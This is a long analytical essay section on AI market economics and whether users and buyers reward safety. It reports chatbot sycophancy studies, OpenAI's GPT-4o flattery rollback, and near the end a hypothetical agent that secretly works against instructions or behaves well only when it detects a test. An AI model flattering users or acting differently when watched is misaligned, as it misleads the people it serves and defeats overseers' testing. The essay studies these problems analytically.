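The ambitious version of the first claim is about whole markets, so the accounts of single products cannot settle it. People who think markets reward generality point to how much companies spend on general models and how fast the makers of those models are growing, though a company can grow fast and have a high valuation without making an operating profit.

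### What companies spend on generative AI

The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures publishes some of the most widely quoted figures on AI spending. Its researchers estimated that companies spent about $37 billion in 2025 on generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025).

| Category | Spending in 2025 | Typical purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | $12.5 billion | Paying for each request that a company's own software sends to a general model |
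| Horizontal products | $8.4 billion | A chatbot for all staff |
| Departmental products | $7.3 billion | A coding assistant |
| Industry-specific products | $3.5 billion | Software that writes notes on doctors' appointments |
| Model training | $4.0 billion | Computing to train or adapt a model |
| Data and other infrastructure | $1.5 billion | Software that connects a model to company records |

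Departmental and industry-specific products, which come closest to bounded products, accounted for $10.8 billion, or 29% of the total. Model access and horizontal products accounted for $20.9 billion, almost twice as much.

Menlo surveyed 495 people who make decisions about AI at American companies that already use it, so the survey missed companies that had tried AI and given up. Menlo combined the answers with public information about AI sellers to estimate the size of the market. It ranked Anthropic, in which it is an investor, first among model providers, with 40% of companies' spending on model access. Anthropic's own accounts confirm that it was growing very fast, but the market shares depend on Menlo's estimates.

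The next edition, Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), reports $176.8 billion in enterprise AI spending, up from $33 billion a year earlier. Its 2025 figure is lower than the previous edition's, probably because it leaves out the $4 billion for model training. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese news report on the survey, describes the $176.8 billion as an annualised rate reached by September, so total spending over the calendar year will probably be lower. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 69% of the $176.8 billion, compared with 50% in 2025.

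Coding is the largest market for AI applications, at $34 billion. General developers' own coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, grew from $1 billion to $24 billion. All other coding products grew 2.9 times, to $10 billion, but their share of the market fell from about three-quarters to 29%. Specialised sellers can therefore grow quickly while general developers take most of the new business.

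A coding agent is hard to classify because its makers sell it for one kind of work, but it runs on a general model. If it counts as a bounded product, much of the success of developers of general models comes from selling bounded products.

AI spending in healthcare grew from about $1.5 billion to $3.7 billion, not counting the general developers' own applications. That was fast by ordinary standards but much slower than the growth in coding. In customer service, spending rose 4.3 times to $2.7 billion, and the leading sellers were two specialised companies, Sierra and Decagon, according to SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026). Established software companies took 91% of AI spending by IT departments and 68% of AI spending by human resources departments. In these fields, already being part of the customer's work seems to matter more than having the most general product.

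### What the spending totals leave out

Estimates of AI spending in 2025 vary about 40-fold. Dubach (2026) compared four of them in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* and traced most of the difference to what each one includes.

| Estimate for 2025 | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | $37 billion | Generative AI that companies buy |
| Sum of sellers' figures | $100–135 billion | AI revenue that sellers have disclosed, as a run rate |
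| IDC, a research firm | $307 billion | Software, services and some hardware for all types of business AI |
| Gartner, a research firm | $1,478 billion | All of this plus chips, servers, and phones and computers with AI features |

Gartner's total includes $298 billion for smartphones but only $14 billion for generative models. Some sums also count the same money twice, such as the roughly $11 billion of Microsoft's AI run rate that came from reselling OpenAI's models and is also in OpenAI's figures. Only $63 billion to $73 billion of the sellers' revenue appears in official filings or in dollar figures that executives gave on earnings calls.

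Menlo's total covers only generative AI and excludes AI features inside existing software, so it omits the older bounded AI that has made money for decades, such as FICO's fraud scorer and the systems that choose advertisements. IDC counts older AI too, and Dubach reports that generative AI made up only about 17% of IDC's total in 2024. Much of the other 83% presumably went to systems that make one kind of prediction, though IDC does not sort its figures by scope.

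Advertising shows how much this omission could matter. Meta's advertising revenue in 2024, which depended on its narrow ranking systems, was nearly as large as Menlo's whole market in 2026. Advertisers also pay for Meta's huge audience, so the ranking systems account for only part of that revenue.

Some spending on model access also goes towards bounded products. When a contract-review product sends a document to Claude, for example, its maker's payment to Anthropic counts as model access. Bounded products' share of Menlo's 2025 total could therefore be anywhere from the 29% above, if none of the $12.5 billion spent on model access went towards them, to about 63%, if all of it did. Menlo's figures do not narrow this range.

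It could be well above the minimum, judging by Anthropic's largest customers. Two unnamed customers provided nearly a quarter of the company's 2025 revenue, according to a Reuters report cited in Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026). They were probably the makers of the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. In 2025, VentureBeat attributed about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $5 billion run rate to those two products.

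A "horizontal" AI product, meaning one that workers in any role can use, can still have a limited purpose. *The AI Application Spending Report* (Moore, Andrusko and Amble, 2025) used payments by customers of Mercury, a financial technology company, to list the 50 AI applications on which start-ups spent most. It classed 60% of the companies as horizontal, but many of their products do only one thing, such as taking notes in meetings or editing video. OpenAI and Anthropic ranked first and second, and the 60% is a share of companies, not of spending. Moore and her colleagues work for a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

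Spending can also be a poor measure of how much AI people use, because prices differ so much. Anyone can download and run an open model, so companies compete to offer it cheaply. Menlo Ventures found that open models handled 19% of American companies' AI use but received 4% of the spending. 岳 gives average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) This price difference accounts for the whole gap, since 19 units at $0.13 cost $2.47 and 81 units at $0.70 cost $56.70, which gives open models about 4% of the total. If a specialised company moves its product from an expensive general model to a cheap tuned one, its market looks smaller when measured by spending, even though customers get just as much work done.

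### The general developers' accounts

Anthropic had to publish detailed accounts before it listed its shares in November 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives unaudited results for the second quarter, the third quarter and the first half. Subtracting the second quarter from the first half gives the first-quarter results.

| 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
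|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about 12 times that of a year earlier. The company blamed its operating loss mainly on two costs. It spent $5.0 billion on computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing under long contracts, and recorded a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

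The net loss for the nine months was far larger, at $104 billion, but it is little guide to whether selling AI is profitable. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that $94.3 billion of it was a non-cash charge on convertible notes and similar financing. Convertible notes are loans that investors can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the shares it might have to hand over became more valuable, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. The operating loss for the same nine months was $1.3 billion, or 4% of revenue, compared with $5.2 billion a year earlier.

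In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, according to *After Anthropic, AI's low-calorie growth is over* (Monasterio, 2026). They did so despite an operating loss because some expenses, such as the donation charge, don't use cash when the company records them. So by late 2026 Anthropic was close to breaking even but had not yet shown that it could make a steady profit.

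Anthropic's plans depend on much more growth. Its 10 November filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. Reports of the total differ because its 2 November filing gave $895.4 billion. Of the newer total, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) adds that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of likely payments because those contracts have no fixed dollar amount.

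At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in $67.8 billion in revenue a year, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), so it could cover a shortfall for a while. But Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has said a developer that buys computing and misjudges its growth by even a year could go bankrupt. A company that rents the model for its bounded product can usually cut its computing costs if sales fall.

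Investors expect the growth to continue. *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) counted only the shares outstanding after the sale and calculated a value of $1.02 trillion at $78 a share. That comes to about $1.09 trillion at $83. The larger figure presumably includes shares that Anthropic has promised to employees and others. Even the lower valuation is 16 times the annualised third-quarter revenue, and the company made an operating loss.

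OpenAI's figures are older and less complete. Its revenue was about $13 billion in 2025. Dubach puts its run rate at about $20 billion at the end of that year and $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The year-end run rate was higher than the year's revenue because sales had grown so quickly. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI reportedly had an operating loss of $7.8 billion on revenue of $4.3 billion. Investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026. It has since filed to go public and may list its shares in 2027, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* (2026).

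These accounts are strong evidence that customers will pay general developers a lot of money, but weaker evidence that they are paying for generality, because so much of the money is for programming. Ramp, which provides company payment cards, tracks AI spending by American businesses. Its *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026. A model trained on many subjects may well be better at programming, but most of these customers seem to be buying it for one kind of work.

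Ramp found that, among its customers, 1% of businesses provide 80% of the money paid to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that most of those businesses are venture-backed technology and finance companies. Ramp's customers are not typical of all companies, so the share may differ elsewhere. Revenue could fall quickly when investors become more cautious if much of it comes from start-ups that depend on new investment.

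### When share prices fall before sales do

In late January 2026, Anthropic released 11 plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Each plug-in adapts the agent to one type of job, and the legal one could review contracts and check whether a company was following regulations. Within days, shares in companies that sell software and information to professionals fell sharply. Thomson Reuters, which runs the legal database Westlaw, fell as much as 18%, and the online legal service LegalZoom fell nearly 20%. Monasterio, who runs a company that sells AI to insurers, cites Bloomberg's estimate that shares in software, financial services and asset management lost about $285 billion in value.

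This shows that investors thought a general developer could take these companies' business, but not that customers had left, because the plug-ins had been available for only a few days. The plug-ins are also evidence that bounded products matter, since Anthropic was adapting a general agent to particular trades rather than relying on its breadth alone.

Sales later in the year only partly supported the investors' fears. Menlo estimates that AI lowered growth in sales of subscription business software from about 13% to 11%, in a market of more than $600 billion, as SaaStr reports. Sales still rose, but by about $12 billion less than they would have without AI. Menlo found little evidence that companies were replacing the systems that hold their customer, staff and accounting records. It also found that 55% of additional AI spending came from new budgets and 22% from software budgets. More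 than half of that 22% went to established software companies that had added AI to their products. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and so has some interest in showing that AI expands the market, but these estimates fit a slowdown better than a collapse.

Chegg is an American company that sells students subscriptions to worked answers and other homework help. In May 2023 its chief executive said that interest in ChatGPT was reducing the number of new customers, and Chegg's shares fell 48% in a day. Revenue then fell from $767 million in 2022 to $618 million in 2024. In October 2025 the company said it would cut about 45% of its staff, blaming AI and a loss of visitors from Google, which had begun answering more questions on its own search page.

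Chegg had a well-known name in its field and a huge private archive of solved problems, two of the advantages that are supposed to protect a specialised seller. These didn't help much because a general chatbot could answer most of the same questions, often for free, and students could switch whenever they liked. A hospital can't replace a certified device so easily. Chegg had also relied largely on answers written by human experts, so its decline is stronger evidence that general AI can displace a narrow information service than that it can displace narrow AI.

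### What specialised companies earn

Specialised companies have kept growing in law and medicine, but the ones with published profits are mostly older businesses that have added AI to what they already sold.

| Company and field | Revenue | Profit | Valuation by private investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters, legal and tax information | $7.3 billion (2024) | $2.1 billion operating profit | None, shares are listed |
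| Harvey, AI for law firms | $190 million (run rate, end of 2025) | Not published | $11 billion (March 2026) |
| Doximity, network and AI tools for doctors | $570 million (year to March 2025) | $223 million net profit | None, shares are listed |
| OpenEvidence, medical answers for doctors | More than $100 million (run rate, early 2026) | Not published | $12 billion (January 2026) |

Thomson Reuters earns most of its money from subscriptions to information that its own editors have organised. Doximity earns most of its money from drug companies and hospitals that want to reach doctors. Both had those businesses before generative AI. Their profits show that a company can do well by serving one profession, but not how much the AI itself earns. OpenEvidence is free for doctors and, like Doximity, relies on advertising, so its revenue shows that advertisers value doctors' attention but is weaker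 evidence of what doctors would pay for better answers.

Harvey is closer to a test of limited-purpose generative AI, since law firms pay for the product itself. It is built on general models, so part of its revenue goes to companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Its growth shows that lawyers will pay for something more than a general chatbot, but whether that is a good business depends on Harvey's costs, which are unpublished.

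Valuations in this group don't show whether investors prefer general or specialised AI companies. Harvey was valued at about 58 times its revenue run rate, while Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation was about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. But investors often pay more per dollar of revenue for a small company that might become many times larger.

Translation is a less encouraging case. RWS, a British company that combines human translators with its own translation software, had revenue of about £690 million in the year to September 2025, slightly less than the year before, and its adjusted profit fell by more than a third. DeepL, a German company whose main product is a specialised translation model, reached a valuation of $2 billion in 2024, but that does not show that it is profitable. General models translate common languages well, and a customer who already pays for one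 gets translation at almost no extra cost. A company selling only translation cannot match this economy of scope, except where errors are serious enough that customers want a person to check the result.

### Falling prices

In June 2026, customers of companies that develop general-purpose AI were complaining about their bills. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* describes a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. A consultant said one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk that businesses would switch to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating".

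Anthropic's revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters despite the complaints. Growth then slowed sharply among Ramp's customers. In October, their spending on tokens rose only 0.5% at Anthropic and 2.1% at OpenAI, although they used more tokens. Ramp reports that the average price of a token fell 21% in a month. At that rate, prices would fall about 17-fold in a year, but one month is a poor basis for a forecast, and the average also falls when customers move to cheaper models.

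Fireworks AI benefits from the demand for cheaper models. It runs open models for its customers and helps them tune a model on their own data for a particular job. In October 2025 it reported annualized revenue of more than $280 million, and investors valued it at $4 billion, about seven times its July 2024 valuation. It has not reported a profit. A small tuned model can make a product independent of OpenAI and Anthropic, though the open model it is built on has usually had general training. Menlo left companies that run models for others, including Fireworks, out of its 2025 total, so the total missed some of the spending on alternatives to the large general models.

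Companies seem to use these services alongside the leading general models. According to Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), 5.8% of businesses that bought AI in June 2026 used a platform for running open and other models, up from 4.5% in January. Of the businesses using these platforms, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. They spent far more on AI per employee than the typical buyer, so they don't appear to have chosen cheaper models to spend less overall.

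The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a test falls about 13-fold a year, though the rate varies a lot. The cost of answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. At 13-fold a year, it would have fallen about 47-fold. The estimate is for a fixed level of performance, so a customer who always buys the newest model may save nothing.

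Cheaper models help specialised sellers only if those sellers can keep their own prices up. Suppose a company charges $10 to review a contract. It pays $6 for access to a general model and $3 for everything else, including lawyers who check difficult cases, so it makes $1. If a model of the same quality becomes 13 times cheaper, the $6 falls to about $0.46. At the old price, the company would now make $6.54 on each contract. But its rivals' costs have fallen too, and the general model's developer can offer contract review itself. If competition pushes the price down to $4, the company makes $0.54, less than it did before.

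Developers of general-purpose models face the same problem. Their older models lose value as cheaper ones catch up, while Anthropic's payments for computing are largely fixed. To keep prices high, they have to offer a model that does something customers care about better. Programmers have been willing to pay for one because it can finish work that a cheaper model gets wrong.

Customer service may be different. Ramp found that customer service's share of classified AI spending rose from 0.8% in June 2026 to 13.3% in October, and expects faster, cheaper models to suit much of the work. A chatbot that only handles refunds gains little from a model that can also do advanced mathematics. A specialised seller in this market can choose the cheapest model that does the job well and switch when a better one appears, although its competitors can do the same.

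## Whether users and buyers reward safety

Customers can make safety profitable only if they notice it and let it affect what they buy. Spending figures show what customers bought, but not whether safety influenced their choice. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice is both the customer and the person harmed if the advice is bad, but may want comfort as much as accuracy. In a company, the people who choose an AI supplier often don't use the product themselves, and they may be held responsible for its mistakes.

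### Flattering chatbots

Chatbots tend to agree with users and praise them even when the users are wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy, and it is a product safety problem.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. When people answered general requests for advice, they endorsed what the writer had done or planned to do 39% of the time. The models' average was 48% higher, which seems from the paper's chart to mean 48 percentage points, for a rate of about 87%. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts about personal disputes in which the site's readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong.

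The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read an answer that either supported them or agreed with the Reddit readers. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a critical chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares people who received flattery with those who did not.

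| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, answer labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Neither the tone nor the label significantly changed these effects. Participants rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher for quality and said they were about 13% more likely to return with similar questions. Many described the flattering AI as "objective" or "fair". Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford University (2026) that users know models flatter them, but this general knowledge apparently doesn't help them much when they are the ones being flattered.

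These results have two weaknesses as evidence about sales. Participants only said they would return. Also, the alternative was an AI that disapproved of what they had done, whereas a company could sell a chatbot that neither flatters nor disapproves.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study in which 1,364 people were assigned to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day. Throughout the study, users of the flattering AI found it more helpful and felt better understood than users of the other two AIs. By the end, they were also slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than the neutral AI's users were, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale.

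In a separate test, 500 people tried all three AIs without labels and chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. A majority, 54.6%, chose the flattering AI. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging AI more often mentioned objective advice. Although the flattering AI won, the 45% who did not choose it might be a large enough market for a company that sells a more candid product.

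People's survey answers suggest a different preference. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other quality they wanted from AI. Economists call this a stated preference, as opposed to a revealed preference, which is what people's choices show. Ratings people give after use fall somewhere between the two.

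Naveed and Fain compared a model's accuracy with users' ratings of it. They told one version of the model to put accuracy first, one to flatter mildly and one to flatter strongly, and gave a fourth no special instructions. On a test that repeatedly pressed the model to change its answers, the accurate version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the strong flatterer 8.7%. Then 398 people each used one version to discuss public policy or get comments on emails they had written. Those who used the accurate version found it less respectful and less satisfying than users of the other three found theirs.

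However, users did not rate the strong flatterer significantly higher than the ordinary model. With only about 50 people per version in each task, the study could have missed a small difference. Still, the result suggests that a company can remove extreme flattery without displeasing users but will lose some approval if it goes further. The accurate version's users also did not write noticeably better emails, so they saw no benefit from the extra accuracy to make up for the less pleasant conversation.

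### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI faced this choice in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version did well on the usual tests, including those for mathematics, coding and chat. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users who tried it seemed to like it.

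Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four of them said that users in an A/B test preferred the answers from a new version of ChatGPT and were more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version felt wrong because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI trusted the user data and completed the release on 25 April.

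Users began mocking the model's flattery almost immediately. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to run a trial phase with volunteers, and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests looked good.

The restored version was also sycophantic, but OpenAI kept it, partly for its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. These cases don't show how often the chatbot caused a crisis, since people already in distress may turn to it for help.

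*Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by To Vima, gives more evidence that flattery helped the business. It says people at OpenAI credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. The company had trained updates on millions of comparisons in which users picked the answer they preferred. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, by ziyunli, quotes another *Journal* report as saying that early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Approval therefore rose much more than task success did.

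When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

Safety and sales conflict directly here, because the chatbot's agreement made people want to come back and also made its advice less reliable. A bank's customers complain when its fraud scorer wrongly blocks a payment. But when a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a quarrel was entirely the other person's fault, the customer is pleased and may give the answer a thumbs-up. A company that trains its chatbot on those ratings will get more of the same behaviour.

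The case doesn't show how large the commercial effect of flattery was. The April update also changed the model's memory and used newer data, so the A/B test measured the combined effect of these changes. ChatGPT missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), but rivals were also improving quickly. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week* reports that early in 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month. ChatGPT therefore grew quickly with a less flattering default model, though it might have grown faster with a more flattering one.

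### Whether trust wins in the long run

People who think safety pays can reply that flattery, like a sales trick, works only until customers find out. On this view, a company that measured satisfaction over months instead of days would see users leave a chatbot that gave them bad advice.

There is some evidence that users reward safety. The public objected to the April update within days, even though users in the A/B test had liked it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, found that some people who noticed flattery stopped using AI for emotional matters and kept it for practical tasks. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o completely in February 2026, partly because it had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose it on a given day, but this understates its appeal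 because only paying users could select it, and they had to do so for every new chat.

The best evidence on regret comes from Anthropic's users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an AI system to look for conversations in which Claude might distort a person's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. Examples include confirming a conspiracy theory and writing a message to a partner that the user sends unchanged. Of 1.5 million conversations, about one in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, the most common of the three severe risks.

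The researchers then examined more than 500,000 exchanges that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to exchanges with moderate or severe potential for harm. But Anthropic reports that approval fell below the usual rate when people seemed to have acted on Claude's moral judgements or sent messages it had written for them. Some wrote that they regretted it immediately. People who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave high ratings.

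Regret can therefore correct the market when people see the result of bad advice and blame the advice, but not when the harm itself stops them from recognising the mistake. The ratings come from people who chose to give them, and the researchers could detect regret only if someone returned to the same conversation and mentioned it. Neither pattern therefore gives a reliable estimate of how many customers a company would lose.

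Ibrahim and colleagues' trial is evidence against the reply, since the flattering AI kept its advantage after three weeks of use. But the researchers scheduled the conversations, so the trial can't show whether people would have stopped using the flattering AI on their own. A company could test this by randomly assigning new users to a more or less flattering version and comparing how many in each group still subscribed a year later.

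A product's purpose affects how serious the conflict is. Anthropic found some potential for distortion in about 9.5% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in almost none about software development. A product limited to relationship advice would therefore face the problem more often than a general assistant, while one limited to programming would avoid most of it, because code that doesn't work soon disappoints the user however friendly the assistant is.

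### What organisations say about choosing AI

Business buyers often name security or trust as a reason for choosing a supplier. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 senior executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that employs Wang, Kahl and Xu, paid for the work and invests in OpenAI. An outside company chose the participants from its database by set criteria, not at random, and all of them already used AI.

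Of these companies, 65% preferred products from established suppliers when they were available, citing trust, easy integration with existing systems and simple purchasing. More than a third preferred closed models to open ones, partly for data security. Trust involves safety if it means that a supplier protects data or that its product works reliably, but not if it only means that the supplier will still exist in five years.

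In Menlo Ventures' 2024 survey of 600 American IT decision-makers, "security and safety" was the most common reason companies gave for changing their AI models, at 46%, just ahead of price at 44% and performance at 42%. That answer combines the security of a company's own data with safety for other people, which the company has less reason to pay for, so the result is limited evidence that buyers reward safety.

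Companies' behavior looks different. When Menlo surveyed 150 technical leaders in mid-2025, only 11% had changed suppliers in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Menlo concluded that performance drove these decisions. Wang and colleagues found that 75% of the Anthropic customers in their survey were using its most advanced models at the time, and that companies accepted a higher total cost when a closed model was more capable. Buyers may still require a minimum level of security before they compare performance. If so, a supplier would lose sales by falling below that minimum but earn little extra by exceeding it.

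Companies also abandon many AI projects. S&P Global Market Intelligence (2025) surveyed more than 1,000 people at companies in North America and Europe. *Generative AI experiences rapid adoption, but with mixed outcomes* reports that the share of companies that had dropped most of their AI projects rose from 17% to 42% in a year. Respondents named cost, data privacy and security risks as the main obstacles. This is good evidence that safety worries can reduce AI sales overall, but a safer supplier earns nothing from an abandoned project unless the company tries again with that supplier.

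### What people actually pay

Prices are firmer evidence than surveys because customers are spending their own money. Obi, a company that compares taxi prices, collected nearly 90,000 ride offers in San Francisco in spring 2025 for its report *The Road Ahead*. A Waymo ride cost $20.43 on average, compared with $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. Waymo was growing quickly, so many people were willing to pay about 31% more than Uber's price for a limited-purpose product with a better safety record than human drivers.

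Passengers may have paid the extra $4.85 for things other than safety. A driverless car offers privacy, a smooth ride and, in 2025, some novelty, and its passengers don't tip. To find out how much of the extra was for safety, researchers would have to change what passengers know about safety and keep the rest of the ride the same.

Choice experiments can measure whether buyers will pay for safety. Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2023) ran one on internet-connected home devices in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* They showed people labels describing how well each device protected its owner, and designed the study so that participants did best by stating the price they were really willing to pay. People offered significantly more for devices with better protection. The result suggests that buyers will pay for safety when it protects them and a label makes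 it easy to see. It may not apply to chatbots, because a chatbot's behaviour is much harder to describe than a smart device's privacy settings.

Safety for other people is harder to sell. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) asked Americans about driverless cars that would sacrifice their own passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants wanted other people to buy such cars, but preferred to have a car that protected its passengers no matter what. These choices were hypothetical, and the situation almost never arises with real cars. Even so, people who sincerely approve of safety for strangers may not buy it, which is the usual problem with externalities.

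### Why buyers judge control safety badly

Customers can pay more for a safer system only if they can tell which system is safer. They can for many kinds of product safety, because ordinary mistakes are frequent and someone notices them. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025*, a survey of nearly 2,000 people, about a third of respondents said inaccurate AI had harmed their organisation in some way. Users are less likely to recognise flattery as a mistake, because they enjoy it.

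Failures of control are usually too rare for a buyer to find. Suppose a company tries an office agent on 300 tasks before buying it. If the agent makes a certain mistake once in 100 tasks, the company has a 95% chance of seeing it. If the agent secretly works against its instructions once in 100,000 tasks, the chance is only 0.3%. A longer trial may not help, because an agent might behave well whenever it detects a test, or misbehave only with access that no sensible company would give it during a trial.

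George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains why sellers may stop offering high quality when buyers can't recognise it. Suppose a reliably controllable agent is worth $100 a month to a company and a less controllable one is worth $80. If half of the agents on sale are of each kind and the company can't tell them apart, it will pay at most $90 for either. A developer that spends an extra $15 a month to make its agent controllable gets the same $90 as its rivals, even though the company would pay up to $20 more for a controllable agent than for a less controllable one if it could tell which was which. Careful developers then have a reason to stop spending the $15, and once they do, every agent on sale is worth only $80.

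Independent testing can partly solve this. For instance, Gray Swan's published cheating rates let a buyer compare one aspect of control across many models without running the tests itself. A supplier can also accept liability for failures. This costs less if its product seldom fails, but it only helps if the supplier could pay for the worst failures.

Buyers learn more from their own tests when an AI has a narrow purpose. A bank can run last year's card payments through a fraud scorer and count its mistakes, but it has no comparable set of past cases for a general office agent. If the scorer runs on a general model, the test covers only the model's fraud scoring, not its other abilities.

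## What AI companies disclose about the price of safety

Developers know more than anyone about the sales they have won or lost over safety. They seldom publish this information, but US law requires a company to describe its business and its risks before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic did so in a prospectus published on 26 October 2026. Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

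Investors can sue a company whose prospectus contains a false statement or leaves out something important. Warning of a loss that never happens carries little risk, so companies have good reason to warn of even unlikely losses. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. Anthropic's statement that something "could" reduce its revenue is therefore evidence only that its lawyers thought it possible. Its statements about past events are much stronger evidence, because it would be liable if they were false.

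The prospectus also has to attract investors, which gives Anthropic a reason to sound like an ordinary business. The blogger thezvi, who went through it in detail, thinks it plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

### Customers who left over a safety rule

The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) notes that Anthropic presents itself to investors as a safety-first company. Its executives say this reassures corporate buyers. In a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, chief executive Dario Amodei describes how he thinks good practice spreads. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then take more interest in it. He adds that "Sometimes there is also a similar dynamic for customers".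 *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes this passage and points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its values. Amodei also says only that the dynamic "sometimes" applies to customers, which is a weaker claim than saying that extra safety usually raises profit.

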